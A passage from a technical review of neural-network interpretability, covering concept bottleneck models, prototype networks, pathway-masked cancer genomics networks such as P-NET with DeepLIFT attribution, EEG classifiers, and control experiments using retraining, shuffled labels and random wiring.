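Park takes the opposite approach and tries to prevent leakage by passing f only zeros and ones. The model draws these values at random according to each concept's probability and averages the resulting predictions. In the two-species example, f would receive a 1 in 90% of the draws for one species and 80% for the other, so this concept alone could change the probability of a class by at most 10 percentage points. Models of this kind often lose accuracy. Park's model compensates by learning typical combinations of concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates the others.

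On CUB, this model's accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 67.3% for a standard model that passes on zeros and ones and 67.5% for one that passes on probabilities. Five corrections raised it to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the standard model with zeros and ones. Corrections are unusually effective on this dataset because all photographs of a species share their labels, and a few true labels can nearly identify the species. Park reports that the model doesn't suffer from leakage, but using zeros and ones doesn't rule leakage out in principle, since training on the class can still favour a wrong concept value that helps the prediction. It also doesn't ensure that the network predicts each concept from the right part of the image.

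### Concept layers added after training

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some methods leave a trained network unchanged and add a concept layer on top. They learn the concepts from a separate set of labelled images, or from labels that a vision-language model generates, and train a new classifier on the concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores in such layers measure the concepts they are named after.

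The first test replaced the concepts with random ones, giving each unit a random mixture of the network's features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random units. Layers with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

Random mixtures can preserve all the information in the features. Suppose the network's features a always lie in a space of m dimensions, so that a = Uz for some list z of m numbers. K random mixtures give the scores c = Pa = PUz. If K is at least m, the matrix PU can almost always be undone, which recovers z from c, and then a from z. A linear classifier on the random scores can therefore reproduce the original classifier exactly, and an attribution from these scores to the class would add up just as well as one from real concepts.

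To test the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square. The rule that maps concepts to classes is known for these images, since an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class "red striped square". They compared a classifier trained on the concept scores with one that applies this rule. With 36 classes, random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

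| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but abstract patterns as images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

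The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row because it learned to use whatever information the scores contained. The correct rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. For a layer that had learned "striped" and "red" from abstract patterns, accuracy fell from 100% to 21%. Concept accuracy isn't a reliable guide either, since one wrong concept is enough to give the wrong class.

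Random label errors did little harm because, unlike systematic errors, they cancel out over many images. If a vision-language model labels every image of water as containing a boat, the concept layer's "boat" unit learns to detect water. The three vision-language models in the table may do better on ordinary photographs, because simple shapes on a white background are unlike most of their training images.

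The correct rule is rarely known in practice, but one can partly check the concepts without concept labels for the new task by training a simple classifier to tell the images used to learn the concepts from those of the new task. The more easily it separates them, the less likely the concepts are to transfer. In these experiments, the correlation between this measure and the actual concept errors was above 0.9. The check doesn't detect errors in the labels.

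### Prototype networks and the patches they display

A prototype network, which has no named concepts, explains a decision by showing a patch of the new image beside a similar patch from a training image. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme et al., 2023) tests whether two such networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, show the right patches.

Both start with a convolutional network that produces a coarse grid of feature vectors. During training, they also learn a set of reference vectors, the prototypes. The network compares each prototype with the vector at every position in the grid. If d is the distance between the two vectors, the similarity is

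log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)] in ProtoPNet, and e^(−d²) in ProtoTree

where ε is a small constant. Both formulas give a high value when d is close to zero. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. ProtoPNet predicts the class from a weighted sum of these values, and ProtoTree passes them through a decision tree. After training, each prototype moves to the nearest feature vector from a training image, so that there is a real image to show for it.

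To display a patch, ProtoPNet stretches the coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image and crops the area with the highest values. ProtoTree does the same after setting every position except the best one to zero. Like class activation maps, both displays rely on the assumption that each grid position represents the corresponding part of the image, although a single similarity may depend on the whole image.

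Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) is a version of LRP for these networks. It passes the highest similarity back through every layer to the pixels, so it accounts for how the network computed that value. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared PRP with the stretched grid, SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, and random maps. They omitted Integrated Gradients because they considered it equivalent to gradient times input in any ReLU network, but this is true only for networks without bias terms.

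They ran a deletion test on the similarity itself, blacking out up to 2% of the image, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The table shows the average share of the original similarity that remained for patches in test images, so lower is better. All four networks use ResNet-50.

| Network and images | Stretched grid | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
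| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the patches the network normally displays were hardly better than random ones. The pixels PRP selected mattered more in every row. On the prototypes' own training images, random deletion lowered ProtoPNet's similarity to 0.77 for birds and 0.60 for cars, so scattered black pixels cause part of the drop in this test wherever they fall.

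Xu-Darme and colleagues then checked how many patches seemed to show the background, meaning that they had less than 5% overlap with the bird. The first figure in each cell is for prototypes and the second for patches in test images.

| Network | Stretched grid | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
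| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

ProtoTree's normal display made it appear to compare branches and sky in half of the test patches, but PRP placed nearly all of these patches on the bird. The change was small for ProtoPNet, whose photographs were cropped around the bird, so even a misplaced patch would often land on it. PRP still placed a sixth of the test patches on the background for the VGG-19 version, which may really have used the background.

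A misplaced patch can also hide a fault in the network. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the same experiments, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display hid the fact that a network relied on an irrelevant mark in the images, such as a watermark.

Even a correctly placed patch doesn't show what it has in common with the prototype's patch. The network may match them on colour, shape or something people can't see, since a short distance between feature vectors doesn't guarantee that the patches look alike. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks built on deep image networks are not interpretable by design.

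Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, share some of these doubts. They use PRP instead of the stretched grid, and apply 22 measures to ProtoPNet and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet. One of their datasets has different backgrounds in the training and test images, so they can check whether prototypes respond to the animal or its surroundings. They judge that prototype networks are not yet reliable enough to assist with decisions, citing earlier studies in which people struggled to guess a model's prediction from its explanation.

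## Case studies in cancer genomics and brain recordings

Scientists often explain a classifier to learn about what it classifies. A cancer biologist who trains a network to recognise aggressive tumours may hope that the genes it relies on also make tumours aggressive. In studies of cancer genomics and brain recordings, researchers have used existing knowledge to design networks whose units represent genes, pathways or frequency bands, then used attribution to rank those units.

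### Turning a pathway database into a network

A biological pathway is a set of molecular interactions that together do a job in the cell, such as repairing DNA. Public databases list the genes in each pathway and the smaller pathways that make up each larger one. To turn such a list into a network layer, the designer writes a mask M with one row per gene and one column per pathway. An entry is 1 if the gene belongs to the pathway and 0 if it doesn't. The layer then computes

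y = f[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b]

where x contains the values of the gene nodes, W the weights and b the biases, and f is an activation function such as ReLU. The symbol ∗ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry.

Suppose gene A belongs to pathways P and Q, while gene B belongs only to Q. After training, the network might compute

P = ReLU(A)
Q = ReLU(A + 2B − 1)
output = P + 3Q

The mask keeps gene B out of the formula for P, but training sets the weights. Gene A has more connections than gene B, yet that doesn't show which gene raised the output more for a particular tumour. That depends on the weights, the tumour's values for both genes and whether each unit is above its threshold. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) examined 42 studies and concluded that even a network whose architecture resembles biology needs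 post hoc methods to trace which nodes and connections mattered.

### How DeepLIFT scores each layer

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, a method that can score every layer of such a network. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and records how much each unit changes between the two. It then works backward from the output and computes a multiplier for every node, which is the node's contribution per unit of change:

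1. Through a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight.
2. Through ReLU or another function of a single input, the multiplier is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. This is the Rescale rule.
3. Along a path, the multipliers multiply. If several paths lead from a node to the output, their products add up.

A node's score is its total multiplier times its change from the baseline. If a tumour has A = 1 and B = 1, and both are 0 in the baseline, the input to Q rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and its output rises by 2, from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/3.

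| Node | Change from baseline | Multiplier to the output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pathway Q | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gene A | 1 | 1 × 1 (through P) + 2/3 × 3 (through Q) = 3 | 3 |
| Gene B | 1 | 2 × 2/3 × 3 = 4 | 4 |

The two pathway scores add up to 7, the change in the output, and so do the two gene scores. Gene B gets the higher score despite having fewer connections.

For a single ReLU unit, such as the spam filter, DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but the two methods can differ in deeper networks. Both can give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose gradient is zero. This matters for networks with tanh units, whose gradients approach zero as their output levels off near −1 and 1.

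Like Integrated Gradients, the Rescale rule gives all the credit for min(A, B) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues propose another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to reduce this problem. The cancer studies below use the Rescale rule.

### P-NET and prostate cancer

In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained P-NET to distinguish primary tumours from metastatic castration-resistant ones, which no longer respond to lowering the patient's testosterone. They used tumours from 1,013 patients, of which 680 were primary and 333 were castration-resistant. The inputs were mutations and large gains or losses in the number of copies of each gene.

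The input feeds into one layer of genes, followed by five layers with a total of 3,007 pathways from the Reactome database. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same nodes. Each hidden layer has its own output unit, and the final prediction is the average of these outputs.

P-NET reached 83% accuracy and an AUC of 0.93 on the test tumours. This AUC means that a randomly chosen resistant tumour has a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen primary one. Logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines did worse. A dense network with the same number of weights had a lower average AUC at every training size from 100 to 811 tumours, although the difference was statistically significant only up to 500. The wiring therefore seems to help most when data are scarce.

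On two outside groups of patients, P-NET correctly classified 73% of primary and 80% of metastatic tumours. Patients whose primary tumours it misclassified as resistant were more likely to have a biochemical recurrence, a return of the cancer that shows up in a blood test.

### How the P-NET study ranked genes

DeepLIFT gives each node one score per tumour. Elmarakeby and colleagues added up a node's scores over all the test tumours and took the absolute value of the total:

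Cᵢ = |Σₛ Cᵢ,ₛ|

where Cᵢ,ₛ is the score of node i for tumour s. Opposing effects cancel in this sum, so a gene that raises the output for some tumours and lowers it for others can get a total near zero.

Well-studied genes belong to many pathways in the database, which gives them more routes to the output. To reduce this bias, Elmarakeby and colleagues divided a node's score by its number of connections, but only if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. This rule creates a sharp step at the threshold. If the threshold were 30 connections, a node with 30 connections and a score of 60 would keep its score, while a node with 31 connections and a score of 62 would fall to 2. The adjusted scores also no longer add up to a change in the output.

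P-NET's extra output units also complicate attribution. DeepLIFT's scores for a layer add up to the change in an output only if the whole effect of the input passes through that layer. P-NET's final prediction is an average that includes an output computed directly from the gene layer, so the pathway layers can account for only part of it.

The highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, which researchers had already linked to metastatic prostate cancer. The types of alteration also matched earlier knowledge, with extra copies of AR, mutations in TP53 and lost copies of PTEN. Less expected genes included MDM4, FGFR1, NOTCH1 and PDGFA. The highest-ranked pathways included cell cycle checkpoints and gene regulation by TP53.

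### The laboratory follow-up on MDM4

TP53 is the gene for p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and the MDM4 protein can block p53. Biologists knew this before P-NET, but they knew less about MDM4's role in resistance to prostate cancer treatment. Elmarakeby and colleagues first counted how often tumours had many extra copies of the MDM4 gene, and found that resistant tumours had them significantly more often. They made this count directly from the patient data, without using the network.

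They then examined an earlier experiment in which researchers had made prostate cancer cells overproduce proteins from a library of 17,255 genetic sequences. The cells grew for 25 days with enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the androgen receptor. Cells that overproduced MDM4 resisted the drug more than cells that overproduced the other genes the study highlighted, such as CDK4 and CDK6.

The most direct test used CRISPR–Cas9 to disable MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines. After 12 days, there were about 50% to 80% fewer living cells than in the controls. Two guide molecules, which direct the cut to different places in the gene, both gave this result, so an accidental cut elsewhere in the genome is an unlikely explanation.

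Finally, Elmarakeby and colleagues treated cell lines with RO-5963, a drug that inhibits MDM4. Lines with a working TP53 gene were more sensitive to the drug than the three lines with a mutated one. This is expected if MDM4 helps tumours by blocking p53, since removing the block does little when p53 is already defective. RO-5963 also inhibits a related protein, MDM2, so this experiment alone can't show how much of the effect came from MDM4.

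### A breast cancer network with a layer of compounds

In *Exploring Mechanisms and Biomarkers of Breast Cancer Invasion and Migration*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2025) present GPC-Net, which adds a layer of chemical compounds above the pathways. It has 18,611 gene nodes, 352 pathways and 3,378 compounds, with connections taken from the KEGG database. Each gene node receives four inputs, because the network also uses methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that can switch genes off.

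The training data came from 1,892 breast tumours. Although the title refers to invasion and migration, the network predicts how abnormal the cells look under a microscope, which is only an indirect measure of how far they will spread. Its AUC was 0.87, but only 0.74 on 200 outside tumours that lacked methylation data. Qian and colleagues report that it beat a dense network while using only 7,400 parameters, but four inputs for each of 18,611 genes require more than 74,000 weights, so the size comparison can't be right as stated.

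DeepLIFT ranked well-known cancer genes such as TP53 and ERBB2 highly, along with ADCY8, which breast cancer researchers had studied much less. Tumours with altered ADCY8 often had altered MYC too. The two genes are close together on chromosome 8, so a single duplication can copy both. If MYC drives the cancer and ADCY8 is only copied along with it, a network can still use ADCY8 to predict tumour grade. As Caraker and colleagues showed for correlated features, equally accurate networks might rank the two genes in either order.

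The laboratory work on ADCY8 doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Three breast cancer cell lines contained more ADCY8 protein than one line of normal breast cells, but nobody changed the amount of ADCY8 to see whether the cells became more or less invasive. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and list further experiments to do, including blocking the gene and measuring how well cells move through a membrane. They also suggest checking whether SHAP on a conventional model finds the same gene.

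### EEG classifiers with readable filters

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Neuroscientists divide the signal into frequency bands, such as alpha (about 8 to 12 hertz) and beta (about 12 to 30 hertz). Moving a hand, or imagining the movement, changes the signal's strength in these bands over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. A classifier can use these changes to infer which movement a person imagined.

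EEGNet processes time and electrode position in separate steps. Its first layer applies the same temporal filters to every electrode. Its second layer learns spatial filters, which are weighted sums over the electrodes. Each spatial filter receives the output of just one temporal filter, so a reader can pair a rhythm with a map of the scalp. The weights of the temporal filters are unconstrained, so the reader has to estimate each filter's frequency after training. For example, a filter that covers a quarter of a second and has weights that go through three cycles has a frequency of about 12 hertz.

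Borra, Fantozzi and Magosso (2020), in *Interpretable and lightweight convolutional neural network for EEG decoding*, make the frequency explicit. The weights in the first layer of their network, Sinc-ShallowNet, follow the formula

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

where n is the time step, sinc(x) is sin(x)/x, and f₁ and f₂ are the lower and upper cut-off frequencies in cycles per time step. Training adjusts only f₁ and f₂. For 32 filters with 65 weights each, this reduces the number of values to learn from 2,080 to 64. A bell-shaped window then reduces the distortion that comes from cutting the filter off after 65 steps. As in EEGNet, each spatial filter belongs to one temporal filter.

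Other designs differ in how much of the filter they fix. *Sinc-based convolutional neural networks for EEG-BCI-based motor imagery classification* (2021) combines the same kind of first layer with EEGNet's later layers. *xEEGNet* (2025), a study of dementia, fixes the frequency bands before training and uses as few as seven filters, so that each band has one scalp map.

Borra and colleagues tested Sinc-ShallowNet on brain recordings from 14 people who moved their hands or feet or rested, and from nine people who imagined moving their hands, feet or tongue. Each task had four classes, and accuracy was 91.2% for real movements and 72.8% for imagined ones. Sinc-ShallowNet significantly beat EEGNet on imagined movements, but the constraint may not be the reason, because EEGNet had only 8 temporal filters and Sinc-ShallowNet did no better when it also had 8.

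### Ranking frequency bands and electrodes

The cut-off frequencies show which frequencies each filter passes, but later layers may not use that filter's output. Borra and colleagues therefore added a post hoc step. They computed the gradient of each class's logit with respect to the output of each temporal filter, took absolute values, and averaged them over electrodes, time steps and test trials. They then averaged over the filters in each band to get the band's importance.

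Some filters had high gradients for every class, so a second score favours filters that matter more for one class than for the rest. This score is the gradient for a class multiplied by the ratio of that gradient to the average for the other three classes. A filter with a gradient of 0.8 for the right hand and 0.4 for every other class scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the right hand. The spatial filters attached to the highest-scoring temporal filters show which electrodes are associated with those temporal filters.

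Borra and colleagues show the results for one person from each dataset. The alpha and beta bands mattered most for imagined hand movements, while beta and low gamma (30 to 50 hertz) mattered most for imagined foot and tongue movements. For real movements, high gamma (above 50 hertz) mattered most for every class. Some of the filters for hand movements gave the most weight to electrodes over the side of the brain opposite the hand, and some of the filters for foot movements gave the most weight to electrodes near the top of the head. These results all agree with earlier physiological findings.

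The high-gamma result needs some caution because the gradient doesn't account for signal strength. Sinc-ShallowNet normalises each filter's output after the point where the gradient is measured. If two filters matter equally after normalisation but one carries a signal ten times weaker, its gradient is ten times larger. High-frequency EEG signals are usually weak, so this may have inflated their scores. Muscles also produce signals at these frequencies. In *Architecture-data matching for EEG-EMG decoding*, an EEGNet that received both brain and muscle recordings gave relatively high weights to the muscle channels, and a separate test that removed each type of recording found that most of the useful information was in those channels.

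In *Unveiling multi-domain signatures of EEG oscillations using a fully-interpretable convolutional neural network*, Borra and Magosso (2025) object that post hoc explanations depend on the choice of method and settings, and that they usually score only the network's input, which shows electrodes and times but not frequencies. Their newer network learns separate electrode and time weights for each frequency filter. For imagined movements, it identified the alpha band, the electrodes over motor areas and the moments soon after the cue as important. But the objection about frequencies applies mainly to ordinary networks, because a network with a band-pass layer has units that represent frequency bands, which a post hoc method can score.

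### A test on simulated EEG

Agreement with physiology can't show whether an attribution describes the network correctly, because nobody knows exactly which parts of a real recording contain the useful signal. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, avoided this problem by simulating recordings. They placed signal sources in a computer model of the head, calculated what electrodes on the scalp would record, and added noise at five levels. They trained a generic convolutional network on three tasks and tested twelve attribution methods.

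| What distinguishes the classes | Chance accuracy | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise | Most accurate attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, direction or source of a brief voltage change | 25% | 99.5% | 73.7% | DeepLIFT |
| Frequency of a burst | 25% | 98.0% | 42.0% | DeepLIFT |
| Location of the source | 50% | 99.0% | 71.7% | Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM |

For the first two tasks, they measured the share of the attribution that fell on the simulated signal. For the location task, they compared the attribution across electrodes with the true pattern on the scalp, because every source reaches all the electrodes to some degree.

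They also repeated the explanations after training on shuffled labels and after replacing the network's weights with random ones. An attribution that barely changes can't describe what the original network learned. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input passed this check and were accurate overall. The plain gradient, the most common method in EEG research, often found the right signal but gave similar maps after randomisation. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* reports a similar split on three real EEG datasets, where Integrated Gradients and the three methods that passed the randomisation check beat random maps, while the plain gradient mostly didn't. Even the better methods were unreliable on some individual recordings.

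These results are a reason to use DeepLIFT to recheck gradient rankings like the one for Sinc-ShallowNet. They don't prove the ranking wrong, because the simulation scored the input to an ordinary network, whereas Borra and colleagues scored whole filters. Grad-CAM's good result for location may not hold for EEGNet or Sinc-ShallowNet, because their spatial filters merge the electrodes early and Grad-CAM explains a later layer.

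### The argument of Oh and Jin

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even when a network predicts well and its explanation is faithful, a scientist can't conclude that the phenomenon works the way the explanation describes. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model, but neither comparison tests the mechanism that produced the outcomes.

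Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. Attribution maps faithfully highlighted both the markers and the lungs, but did not show that only the lungs were medically relevant. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. P-NET's data carry a similar risk, because many of the primary tumours came from one research project and many of the metastatic ones from another. Elmarakeby and colleagues processed all the genetic data in the same way, which removes some of the differences between projects but not those in how each project chose its patients.

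Testing at more hospitals can reveal that a model relies on a misleading feature only if that feature stops predicting the outcome at one of them. If sick patients always lay differently from healthy ones during an X-ray, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture would give the same prediction for every available patient, and no amount of such data could distinguish them. Someone would have to create a case in which the models disagree, for instance by positioning a sick patient like a healthy one, and that requires knowledge about the disease or the procedure.

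The last case involves no misleading feature. One program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one, and another computes n(n + 1)/2, which always gives the same answer. If the phenomenon works like the first program and the trained model like the second, a perfectly faithful explanation of the model describes a multiplication that never happens in the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin also consider networks like P-NET, whose designers build in the structure of the phenomenon. A faithful explanation of such a network may well describe real structure, but that structure came from the designers' assumptions, not the explanation. A mask determines which genes feed into a pathway node, but during training the network learns how to combine them, and the cell may combine them differently.

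Their conclusion still allows that an explanation, combined with outside evidence, can suggest how a phenomenon might work, and other research can then test the suggestion. They mention EEG research among many examples of scientists explaining models to learn about a phenomenon. *What does my network learn?* (Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines how preprocessing, architecture and visualisation affect what one can learn from networks that decode responses to images and sounds. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates* (Eilts, Ivucic and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance propagation to individual EEGNet filters and looks for groups of similar filters across separately trained networks.

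### What the MDM4 experiments add

Elmarakeby and colleagues point out that several layers of P-NET converged on biology related to TP53. By Oh and Jin's argument, this is weaker support than it may seem, because the agreement between layers is partly a consequence of the wiring. The database had already placed genes such as TP53 in those pathways, and a gene's signal can travel upward only through the pathways it belongs to. If the gene matters to a pathway layer's output, at least one of those pathways must matter too.

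The CRISPR experiment provides a different kind of evidence because it altered the cancer cells themselves. Disabling MDM4 reduced the number of living cells, and this would be equally good evidence if someone had picked MDM4 at random. The drug experiment tells us more about the mechanism, since the drug's effect depended on whether TP53 was intact. Together with what biologists already knew about MDM4 and p53, these results support the claim that MDM4 helps some prostate cancer cells grow. Both experiments used cells in a dish, so they don't establish that blocking MDM4 would help patients. ADCY8 is still only a candidate in breast cancer, because the experiments on it measured the gene's activity without changing it.

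The experiments provide much less evidence about the quality of P-NET's ranking. One success can't show how often its highly ranked genes matter, or whether a simpler method would have done as well. To find out, researchers could disable a sample of high-ranked and low-ranked genes, chosen without regard to their known biology, and compare the effects. The enzalutamide experiment already covers thousands of genes, so comparing all of its results with P-NET's ranking would be an easy first step, at least for genes that promote resistance when cells overproduce them. Researchers have since tested the ranking by retraining P-NET and by randomising its pathways.

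## Retraining, artificial data and random wiring as controls

The published gene and pathway scores for P-NET come from a single trained network. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) investigated how much of each score came from the tumour data and how much from the random starting weights or the wiring. They reviewed 25 similar models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and only one whose developers had compared its scores with those of networks trained on shuffled labels.

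### Fifty copies of one network

The theorem of Caraker and colleagues suggests that networks trained from different starting weights may rank correlated genes differently. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 50 replicate networks with the same architecture and data as P-NET but different random starting weights. The replicates predicted about as well as the published network, so there is no reason to trust its node scores more than theirs. Many nodes got similar scores in the replicates, but a considerable number did not. In each of the last two pathway layers, the published network's top node ranked second in the replicates.

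DTox, a network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the node scores of two replicates ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, where the nodes that scored highest in one network scored lowest in the other.

Averaging over replicates reduces this randomness, but it can't remove a bias that all the replicates share or show what would change with a different architecture. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, compared P-NET with a graph network of similar accuracy, training each 30 times. For 50 of the 102 test patients, the two designs gave probabilities of metastatic cancer that differed by at least 10%, and the starting weights didn't explain the difference.

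### Why well-connected units score highly

Suppose ten genes all have the value 1 in every metastatic tumour and 0 in every primary one, so that each gene predicts the class perfectly. Pathways A and B receive four genes each, while C and D receive one each. In the next layer, R receives A and B, and S receives C and D. If every weight is 1 and the output is R + S, a metastatic tumour gives these scores, measured from a baseline of zero:

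| Unit | Direct inputs | Genes that reach it | Score | Score per direct input | Score per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

R scores four times as high as S, although all the genes are equally informative. Training doesn't remove the gap. If all the weights start small and equal, the weight from R to the output grows faster than the one from S, because R's value is larger and so affects the error more.

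Dividing by the number of direct inputs doesn't help either, since R and S both have two. P-NET's developers used a correction of this kind only for nodes with unusually many connections. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that even after this correction, scores correlated strongly with two measures of a node's position in the whole network, and less strongly with its number of direct connections. The two measures are reachability, the number of nodes with a path leading to the node, and betweenness, which reflects how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it.

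They then ran a version of the ten-gene example on P-NET. They marked every gene as mutated and amplified in every metastatic tumour, and as normal in every primary one. The networks predicted almost perfectly, and any difference between node scores had to come from the wiring. The scores differed clearly, and in much the same way in every replicate. On the real data, the top nodes scored far higher than in this control, but many lower-ranked nodes scored no higher.

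In another control, they kept the real inputs but shuffled the labels, so the networks predicted at chance level. The node scores were again reproducible, and about as large as those from the real labels. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 in the control with equally informative inputs. A consistent ranking across replicates is therefore not evidence that the ranking reflects the disease.

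Shuffling the labels probably captures more than the effect of wiring. The inputs stay the same, so a gene that is altered in many tumours still often differs from the baseline and can accumulate a large total score. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in simulated data in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. When no gene carried any signal, the tracked gene ranked higher the more often it was mutated.

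### Subtracting the background

Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct a node's importance by subtracting its average score under shuffled labels from its average score under the real ones. Before subtracting, they put the scores on the same scale with quantile normalisation. For two lists of scores, this replaces the highest score in each list with the average of the two highest, the second highest with the average of those two, and so on. Here is an example with three nodes:

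| Node | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Real, rescaled | Shuffled, rescaled | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |

Node 2 scored twice as high with the real labels as with shuffled ones, but its corrected score is negative because it ranked first in the control and only second in the real data. The corrected scores add up to zero, so some must be negative. They measure whether a node stands out from the other nodes more than expected from its control score.

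In P-NET's gene layer, the corrected score was strongly positive for AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, and positive for MDM4. It was negative for TP53, one of the highest-ranked genes in the original study. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that network bias drives TP53's importance in P-NET. TP53 may still matter in prostate cancer, since researchers had linked it to metastatic disease before P-NET existed. A gene can be well connected, often mutated and important at once, and the correction can't separate these properties. The positive score for MDM4 agrees with the laboratory experiments on that gene, but one gene is little evidence for the method.

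In a broader check, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in each of four cancers (lung, breast, colorectal and prostate) and compared the node scores. Correlations between cancers were 0.55 to 0.83 for the raw scores and −0.02 to 0.47 for the corrected scores. The raw rankings were thus largely the same whichever cancer the network was trained on. But different cancers share some biology, so the correction may have removed some real similarities along with the bias.

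Allemailem, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score Associated with Colorectal Cancer*, correct for connectivity without training extra networks. Their network predicts how soon colorectal cancer will progress. When they ranked genes by total influence, the top of the list filled with parts of the cell's protein-disposal machinery, which belong to very many pathways. Dividing by the number of connections went too far the other way and favoured genes that belong to a single pathway. They therefore sort the genes into 12 groups by number of connections and compute

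z = (S − μ) / σ

where S is the gene's total influence, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in its group. A gene with a total of 60 in a group with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 gets a z of 1. A gene with a total of 12 in a group with mean 6 and standard deviation 2 gets a z of 3, and so ranks higher. This method is cheap, but it adjusts only for direct connections, which may not be enough for units in the later layers of a deep network like P-NET.

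### Planting a known signal

Shuffling the labels shows what a network's importance scores look like when the labels are unrelated to the data. To test whether P-NET can detect a known signal, Miller and colleagues randomly divided real prostate tumours into two groups, then made mutations in one gene more frequent in one of the groups. Whenever P-NET distinguished the groups better than chance, it ranked this gene first. When its predictions were close to chance, all the importance scores were near zero and their order was meaningless.

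Rare mutations were the main obstacle. If a gene was mutated in only 0.1% of the comparison group, P-NET couldn't detect even a strong difference. It did best when the frequency was between 5% and 20%.

Miller and colleagues also created artificial data in which certain genes varied together in one group but not in the other, while each gene's average was the same in both. With 10,000 samples, the area under P-NET's precision–recall curve rose from 0.50 to 0.88 as this pattern became stronger. With 1,000 samples, roughly the number of tumours in the original P-NET study, strengthening the pattern usually made no difference. Even with 10,000 samples, P-NET used the pattern less when other genes made the groups easier to distinguish, and the share of the patterned genes that it recovered fell from 0.8 to 0.6. An informative gene can therefore get a low score because the network could classify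 the samples without it.

### Real pathways against random ones

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested whether pathway networks need real pathways. They replaced the pathway connections in 15 published models with the same number of random ones. For example, a pathway with 50 genes got 50 genes chosen at random. They trained the real and random versions of each model 20 times, each time with a different split of the samples into training and test sets. The table shows some of the average scores.

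| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
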